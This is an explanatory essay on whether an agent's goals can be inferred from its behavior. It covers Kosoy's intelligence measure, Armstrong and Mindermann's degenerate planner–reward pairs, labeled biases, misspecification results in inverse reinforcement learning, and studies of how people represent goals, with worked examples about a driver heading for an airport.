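The same problem arises for agents that search explicitly. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers a computable approximation to AIXI with a parameter n that sets how much computation it does. If n is the value of a very fast-growing function, a few bits can specify an enormous amount of computation. The resulting policy may pursue U almost perfectly, but its program is only slightly longer than U plus the approximation procedure. The commenter argues, without proving it, that some very capable agents may therefore get low scores. Kosoy agrees that the point is important and so expects the version without limits on computation to be only a toy model.

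A comment on Campolo's account gives a hypothetical example in which 50,000 bytes of code train a chess program for a year. The trained program has a billion parameters, which take a billion bytes to store, while the check for a win takes 100 bytes. Kolmogorov complexity ignores training time, so the trained program has a complexity of at most about 50,000 bytes.

Kosoy's other version adds penalties for the time and memory needed to produce the policy and to run it. The time penalty is logarithmic, so that searching through all strings of n bits is penalized about as much as storing n bits. The observer sets the weight of each resource. At a weight of one bit per doubling of time, even 10²³ steps of training add only 76 bits, so whether the chess player gets a high score depends heavily on these weights.

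### How the degenerate pairs fare

Suppose a driver's policy covers a city of 10,000 junctions. She heads for the airport but takes a wrong exit at 1,000 junctions, with no pattern. Encoding the airport as her goal takes 7 bits, the route search 3,000 and the errors 6,282, for a total of 9,289 bits. The table lists scores for four possible goals, with the map treated as known so that the prior adds nothing.

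| Goal | Length of goal (bits) | Shortest policy that does at least as well (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the airport quickly | 7 | 3,007 | 3,000 |
| Take exactly the exits she takes | 9,289 | 9,289 | 0 |
| None (zero reward) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay away from the airport | 8 | 2 | −6 |

With zero reward, every policy does equally well, so "always turn left" is as good as hers. If the goal is to stay away from the airport, she does so badly that always turning left would do at least as well. The same is true of the negated copy of her policy, which gives her the lowest possible reward at every junction. Only the goal of reaching the airport scores highly, so the measure excludes all three of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, as well as the negation of the intended pair.

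This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's propositions, which concern the joint length of a planner and a reward function, because Kosoy's measure has no separate planner. A goal raises an agent's score only if the agent performs well according to that goal, so an indifferent or perverse agent can't get a high score. This assumes a relationship between behavior and goals that observation alone can't justify. Kosoy considers the assumption reasonable and explicitly rejects their conclusion that behavior alone can't reveal a utility function.

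The airport's advantage also depends on there being no simpler rule that gets her there as quickly. If a 40-bit rule about blue signs would do so, the difference falls from 3,000 bits to 33. It falls to zero in a language with the route search built in, so here the constant by which languages differ is the entire score. Kosoy expects the inferred goal to be stable only for policies with very high scores, since there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to an object like a rock.

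The airport's row doesn't include the 6,282 bits that describe the driver's errors. A driver who makes no errors has a shorter program and arrives sooner, so the measure uses that driver's program instead. You can't recover the turns the original driver took from this measure, as you could from a two-part code. The measure also doesn't distinguish random errors from habits.

This requirement therefore can't determine whether a driver likes bakeries. Suppose she departs from the quickest route only to go toward bakeries. If her goal is only to reach the airport, the goal takes 7 bits and the shortest policy that does as well takes 3,007. If she also likes bakeries, a 20-bit clause brings the goal to 27 bits and the shortest policy to about 3,027. The difference is about 3,000 bits in both cases.

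Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* attributes irrational behavior to limits on computation or information, to errors that vanish as the agent approaches the ideal, or to noise, rather than treating it as a fundamental fact about what people want. Her evidence is that people who learn that their behavior is irrational recognize this and change it, unless the matter is too minor to be worth the effort. This describes a driver who gives up a slow route once told it is slow better than it describes a smoker who has wanted to quit for years. Kosoy allows that preferences that change over time, as in hyperbolic discounting, may require extending the framework.

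### Whether a capable agent has only one goal

Even if the measure excludes all the degenerate goals, several reasonable ones may remain. Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions. In her formal version, if two goals, each with its own prior, both give a policy a high enough score, then a policy that is optimal for one goal should be nearly optimal for the other. She later wrote that she thought this version was false, though another might work.

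A commenter objected that even a true version would not determine which of two utility functions with the same optimal policy was the real one. Kosoy replied that a helper only has to find behavior that scores well on the real utility function, preferably better than the behavior it has observed, and that recovering the function itself isn't necessarily the aim.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* covers a simpler case, in which the prior is known and the agent is ideal, so its policy is exactly what AIXI would do for some computable utility function. Kosoy conjectured that any two such functions with the same optimal policy are locally equivalent, meaning that among sufficiently similar histories, one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

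A reader asked about squaring a utility function with values between 0 and 1. This isn't a counterexample, because squaring changes how the agent ranks gambles, even though the best outcome stays the best. Before squaring, a guaranteed utility of 0.6 is better than an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.5 on average. After squaring, the guaranteed outcome is worth only 0.36, while the gamble is still worth 0.5.

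The reader's next suggestion did refute the conjecture. It was that changing the value of a bad position in go from −1 to −1.01 shouldn't affect the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed and gave a general construction. If the optimal policy never chooses some action, setting the utility of everything that follows that action to zero leaves the policy optimal, but the new utility function is no longer locally equivalent to the original. She marked the conjecture as false and added that other versions might be true. In a later comment she listed new results in several other parts of her research program, but none on this measure.

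Differences between utility functions can matter to a helper even if they never affect the agent's own choices. Suppose a driver avoids a tunnel because it takes two minutes longer than the bridge. A second utility function matches hers on every other route but assigns no value to any trip through the tunnel. Both functions explain her driving perfectly. If a helper could cut five minutes from the tunnel trip, doing so would be worthwhile under her real utility function but a waste of effort under the other.

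Kosoy hopes to use the measure for what she calls superimitation, in which one agent receives another's policy and pursues the same goals much more effectively. She notes, however, that an observer can presumably infer the goal accurately only as the score grows without limit, and an agent at that limit already acts optimally, so the imitator could not improve on it. At lower scores, improvement is possible, but mistakes about the goal might cancel the gain. Kosoy therefore suggests giving the imitator some advantage over the original agent, such as more actions and observations or faster computers.

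## What extra information can select one planner–reward pair

Kosoy's assumption that an agent does well at pursuing its own goal needs justification from outside the record of behavior. In coding terms, this extra information can be either additional data that some planner–reward pairs predict better than others, or a reason to use a code in which some pairs take fewer bits.

### Labeling mistakes and correct choices

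People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a human observer, like a machine, can't determine a planner–reward pair from behavior alone. People must therefore share normative assumptions, beyond simplicity, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation can't supply these assumptions.

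In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers giving an algorithm a few such assumptions as labeled examples, for example that anchoring is a bias in a certain scenario, or that people are at least weakly rational. For the driver, one label could mark a particular wrong turn as a mistake, and another a turn toward the airport as correct.

These two labels exclude all three degenerate pairs, because each of those pairs makes either every turn a mistake or none of them. They also exclude the negated pair, because a turn toward the airport can't be correct for someone who wants to stay away from it.

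However, a slightly altered degenerate pair fits both labels. Its reward function gives 1 to every turn she takes, except at the labeled mistake, where it rewards the quickest exit. Its planner is greedy everywhere except at that junction. The program for this pair already lists her ten errors, so identifying the labeled one takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a few instructions. Labels are much more effective if the algorithm generalizes from them, for example by concluding that all her departures from the quickest route are mistakes.

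In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labels teach the algorithm roughly what a preference is, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. Without the labels, it can treat these texts as more behavior to predict. A psychologist's statement that anchoring is a bias would then be evidence only of what psychologists write, just as a dishonest politician's speech is poor evidence of what the politician believes.

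In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled to separate with a few examples. Armstrong considers anchoring closer to a taste than to hindsight bias or racial bias, so an algorithm that has learned to classify one bias may misclassify the next. In his chocolate auction, labeling anchoring as a bias reduces the possible explanations from six to three, so choosing among them takes 1.6 bits instead of 2.6. The label may still leave open whether the words "sweet" and "sour" distort the bids or change the taste. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the algorithm already predicts the bids perfectly.

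Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Suppose the driver turns toward bakeries but consistently approves of routes that avoid them. If bakeries distract her, describing both records takes one 20-bit rule in the planner for her driving. If she likes bakeries, it takes 20 bits in the reward function and about 20 more to explain why her approval ignores them. Adding the record of her approvals therefore favors distraction by about 20 bits, provided that her driving and her approval serve the same goal, which they may not if she approves of whatever sounds sensible. The comparison also can't exclude the negated pair, because reversing the reward function and both planners leaves both records unchanged.

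Observers may also disagree about the labels. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Two observers who label the same turn differently will select different pairs, and we can't tell from the driver's behavior which observer is right.

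### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that an agent's preferences are an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose, not a fact about the world. An observer taking Dennett's "intentional stance" treats something as a rational agent in order to predict it, while one taking Armstrong's "preference stance" divides an agent into preferences and rationality in order to satisfy the preferences. An interpretation can work well for predicting an agent but badly for satisfying its preferences, since a planner–reward pair and its negation predict the same actions.

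Armstrong argues that attributing preferences feels like discovering them because evolution has given people an "empathy machine" that models others as similar to themselves. It works like a routine built into a programming language, so humanlike explanations are short for anyone who has it. "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of lightning, although a program that simulates anger would be far longer than the laws of electromagnetism. Armstrong imagines a machine that predicts people perfectly and concludes that they are fully rational, and he writes that it "would not be wrong."

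Veedrac, whose comment prompted the post, compares preferences with temperature. A temperature scale can assign higher numbers to hotter or colder things, and neither scale is simpler, but some things really are hotter than others. Veedrac argues that the numbers in a reward function may likewise be arbitrary even though a person really does prefer happiness to agony. Armstrong denies that a generic outside observer would find any specific preferences in us, but thinks it is enough that we can define them using our own empathy and reflection.

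A quantity measured on an arbitrary scale, such as temperature, need not be arbitrary itself. But anyone can check whether higher readings on a thermometer mean hotter by putting it in hot water. To check whether higher values of a reward function mean that a person wants an outcome more, an observer needs to know at least one outcome that the person wants. Veedrac thinks this can come from knowing which mental states are good, while Armstrong thinks it comes from the observer's own empathy.

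An observer who relies on empathy assumes that others have goals and make mistakes similar to the observer's own, which rules out the negated pair as well as the degenerate ones. Building empathy into a machine would have the same effect, but Armstrong acknowledges that the brain's mechanism for interpreting others may be as hard to isolate as the preferences themselves.

### Tasks with a known goal

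An observer who knows what the driver wants on some trips can use those trips to learn her planner. Suppose she first drives to ten different appointments. The indifferent planner can't account for these trips, because it would make the same turns whatever her destination. The greedy planner can't either, because a reward for arriving doesn't distinguish the exits along the way. A negated planner would have taken her away from each appointment. The known goals therefore rule out all three degenerate pairs and the negated pair, as long as she uses the same planner on every trip.

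Without that condition, her planner could work normally for the ten known destinations and return a fixed policy for any other reward. Simplicity now counts against such exceptions. In the earlier example with blue signs to the airport, the intended pair was much longer than the shortest degenerate pair because only the intended pair needed a route search. If no signs lead to her ten appointments, every account of those trips needs the route search. The trip to the airport then adds 7 bits to the intended account and at least 17 to a degenerate one. The same is true in a language with a built-in route search, but here the record of her trips justifies building it in.

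Known goals can also help explain why she turns toward bakeries. If she does so even when rushing an injured friend to the hospital, the rule that makes her turn probably belongs in her planner rather than her reward. This inference relies on the normative assumption that she wants nothing else on that trip.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested the approach on simulated agents that moved around 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares had positive or negative rewards. One agent was optimal, and five had biases: naive and sophisticated discounting, shortsightedness, and too much or too little confidence that moves would succeed. Six more were the same agents with Boltzmann noise added. The researchers used a neural network as the planner and gave it 8,000 examples of each agent's policy. One method learned the planner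 from 7,000 examples with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. Another method, without any known rewards, first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

To score each method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward the resulting plans earned. The table gives the averages.

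| Source of the planner | Six agents without noise | Six noisy agents | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann-rational agent | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network started near optimal, then trained with the rewards | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network trained with the rewards, no such start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
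| Exact calculation for a near-optimal agent | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. For the optimal agent, however, the exact calculation earned 98.1 percent, and the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy reduced performance far more than learning biases improved it. Their conclusion holds for the agents without noise, but the exact calculation did much worse than the learned planners on the noisy agents.

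A network can predict an agent's moves fairly well without inferring its goals. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards in place, the network trained without a near-optimal start predicted 72 percent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64 percent for the network that had one. But planning with the first network's inferred rewards scored near zero for every agent, which suggests that those rewards were unrelated to the true ones rather than reversed.

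*Human irrationality* (2021) shows that a known bias can even make a goal easier to infer. In one example, an agent can try for either of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational agent stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An overoptimistic agent goes for the larger reward, so its choice gives one bit of information about which reward is larger. An observer who assumed this agent was rational would misread its choice.

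Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier methods for learning people's suboptimality, including those of Evans and colleagues and of Laidlaw and Dragan, assume that a person's policy doesn't change over time. If the driver learns after the known trips to avoid congestion, the observer will apply an outdated planner to the unknown trip. Shah and colleagues assume that the agent plans the same way across similar tasks, which they consider a strong assumption because people may use different shortcuts for different tasks.

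### Assuming a nearly rational planner

An observer who knows none of the driver's goals can still assume that she pursues them fairly well. This assumption excludes the negated pair and the negated greedy pair, since both planners earn as little reward as possible. It doesn't exclude the other two degenerate pairs, because an agent that wants nothing, or wants whatever it does, never gives up any reward.

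Favoring rational planners may make the choice worse. Suppose the code adds one bit to a planner for every minute it wastes, and each of the driver's ten errors wastes one minute. The intended pair becomes ten bits longer, while the pair that rewards every turn she takes stays the same length. The observer also has to exclude that pair by restricting the reward function to a simple form, and exclude the indifferent planner by requiring the planner to respond sensibly to every reward function.

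Even with these restrictions, the assumed planner will be slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove which errors an observer can tolerate. An observer who assumes perfect rationality can tolerate none. One who assumes Boltzmann rationality still identifies the best actions if the real planner gives every action some probability and makes the best action the most probable. The observer can identify how the person would rank all policies only if the real planner is also Boltzmann-rational, though the assumed β may be wrong.

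For example, suppose the driver takes the quickest exit two-thirds of the time and otherwise picks evenly among exits that waste 1, 2 and 10 minutes. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 per minute correctly identifies the quickest exit but concludes that each of the others wastes 1.8 minutes. But if bakeries distract her so strongly that she usually turns toward them, the observer wrongly concludes that those turns are best for her, the same error that resulted from applying a Boltzmann model to the man who smoked every day.

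*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also measures how wrong the inferred reward can be. It defines a distance between two reward functions that is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The paper proves that any planner whose policy changes continuously with the reward, including a Boltzmann-rational one, can produce nearly identical policies from reward functions whose distance is close to 1.

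For example, if a driver chooses between two exits with β equal to 1 and the left exit is better by 0.001, she goes left 50.025 percent of the time. If the right exit is better by the same amount, she goes left 49.975 percent of the time. It takes about 1.4 million choices on average to gain one bit of evidence about which exit is better, and a tiny error in the assumed planner can reverse the conclusion. Requiring larger rewards doesn't help in general, because most of a reward function's size can come from potential-based shaping, which doesn't affect behavior.

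The assumed discount factor also matters. Skalse and Abate prove that however small the error in it, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated. Potential-based shaping is again the reason. Suppose the potential is 1,000 at a café and 0 elsewhere. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 can't distinguish the original reward from the shaped one. But if the driver's real factor is 0.98, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the shaped reward includes a bonus of 10 units (0.01 × 1,000) for each arrival at the café. Wrong assumptions about how actions lead to new states have a similar effect.

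These results describe the worst case over a wide range of reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that a narrower range may avoid some of the problems, though the observer must be sure it contains the true reward. In their earlier paper, they show that an error in the discount factor can be harmless if the reward function rewards only a single transition between states, but only because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best.

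A newer result is more favorable but requires a stronger assumption. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that in every environment, the person behaves exactly as the assumed planner would with a slightly different reward function. This covers people who are slightly mistaken about their objective or more random than the observer thinks. The inferred reward then works about as well in new environments as the person's own behavior does. A helper who relied on it would avoid large errors but might reproduce the person's small ones, such as an occasional detour to a bakery. The result doesn't cover fully deterministic agents, because identifying the reward requires some randomness.

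### Evidence from inside the agent

An observer who can see how an agent reaches its decisions can compare pairs that predict the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has two kings, and the five cards she shares with Bob include another king and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 hands he could have. But he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and settles the bet.

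Alice may want to win money. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, and either could explain the call. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two algorithms she might be following:

1. Estimate her chance of winning from the cards, and call if it is above one-half.
2. Estimate her chance of winning from Bob's behavior, and call if it is below one-half.

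The first algorithm calls because the cards make her almost certain to win, and the second because Bob's confidence suggests that she will lose. Encoding the call takes no bits under either algorithm. But if the observer also has a record of her calculation showing that she used the cards and ignored Bob's behavior, the second algorithm can't explain that record.

More behavior could also distinguish these two algorithms. If Alice saw Bob's cards and knew she was winning, she would call if she wanted money and fold if she wanted Bob to win. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting such a test already relies on many normative assumptions. The negated version of each account would still predict the same choice as the original.

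Alice's internal steps are evidence only if the observer knows what they represent. In the first algorithm, the estimate's name suggests that it is Alice's chance of winning. If it is actually Bob's chance, the same instructions describe someone who calls when she expects to lose. A programmer can choose misleading names, and a brain has no names for its variables. The observer therefore needs a dictionary that relates internal states to things in the world, and choosing the dictionary raises the same problem as choosing the pair.

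Internal evidence can count strongly against the three degenerate pairs. If Alice estimates her chances and compares them with a threshold, she isn't simply looking up an action or a reward for that action. But internal evidence doesn't exclude the negated pair without a reliable dictionary. An observer may find that she chooses the action with the highest number, but the observer still has to establish that high numbers represent outcomes she wants. Conscious feelings could settle this if Veedrac is right that some mental states are recognizably good or bad, but the observer would first have to find those feelings among her internal states.

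### How people represent goals

Research on how people store goals could help an observer choose a code for reward functions. *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) proposes that people first hold a new goal in working memory, which has little capacity, and with practice reduce the goal to a simple rule, such as "all goal images are purple", that they can store in long-term memory. This frees working memory for learning how to reach the goal.

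In the experiments, participants learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. A correct answer produced either a point or an abstract image that the experimenters had just labeled as the goal. In the first experiment, 54 participants learned better from points than from goal images, and they learned less well as the number of different goal images rose from one to four. They didn't need to remember the whole set, because they saw the current goal at the start of each trial.

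A second experiment with 51 participants kept the number of images constant and varied the rule that determined which were goals. Each set had eight figures that differed in shape, color and fill. In "compressible" sets, a single feature distinguished the goals, while in "incompressible" sets, participants had to consider all three. Participants learned better with the compressible sets. They were also asked to press a key whenever a goal image appeared, and those who pressed it faster in one condition than in another tended to learn better in that condition too. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that this correlation doesn't establish which causes the other.

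Description length also depends on the code here. Specifying which four of the eight figures are goals takes 6.1 bits if all 70 combinations are equally likely. Specifying a rule that uses one feature takes 2.6 bits, since three features with two values each give six possible rules. But a short computer program can also describe the incompressible sets. Given one goal figure, the program classifies a figure as a goal if the two share an odd number of features. People evidently find this rule much harder than "all the filled ones", so program length in a general-purpose language is a poor guide to which goals are simple for them.

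An observer could use such findings to give shorter codes to goals that people find easy to represent. This would penalize a reward function that lists every turn the driver takes, but not the indifferent planner with zero reward, which has no goal to represent. Nor would it penalize the negated pair, since "purple is good" and "purple is bad" are equally simple rules.

The experiments also can't show how to infer a goal, because the experimenters told participants what the goals were. The goals were simple, and the participants were university students. Molinaro and Collins leave open whether people compress goals in the same way when they choose the goals themselves, and whether compression leads to systematic errors in how people value new outcomes.

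Suppose someone wants to be healthy but comes to judge each day by her step count. An observer could treat the step count as her goal, or treat health as her goal and the step count as a shortcut in her planner. Evidence that she uses the shorter rule, judging days by step count, doesn't determine which planner–reward pair is correct.
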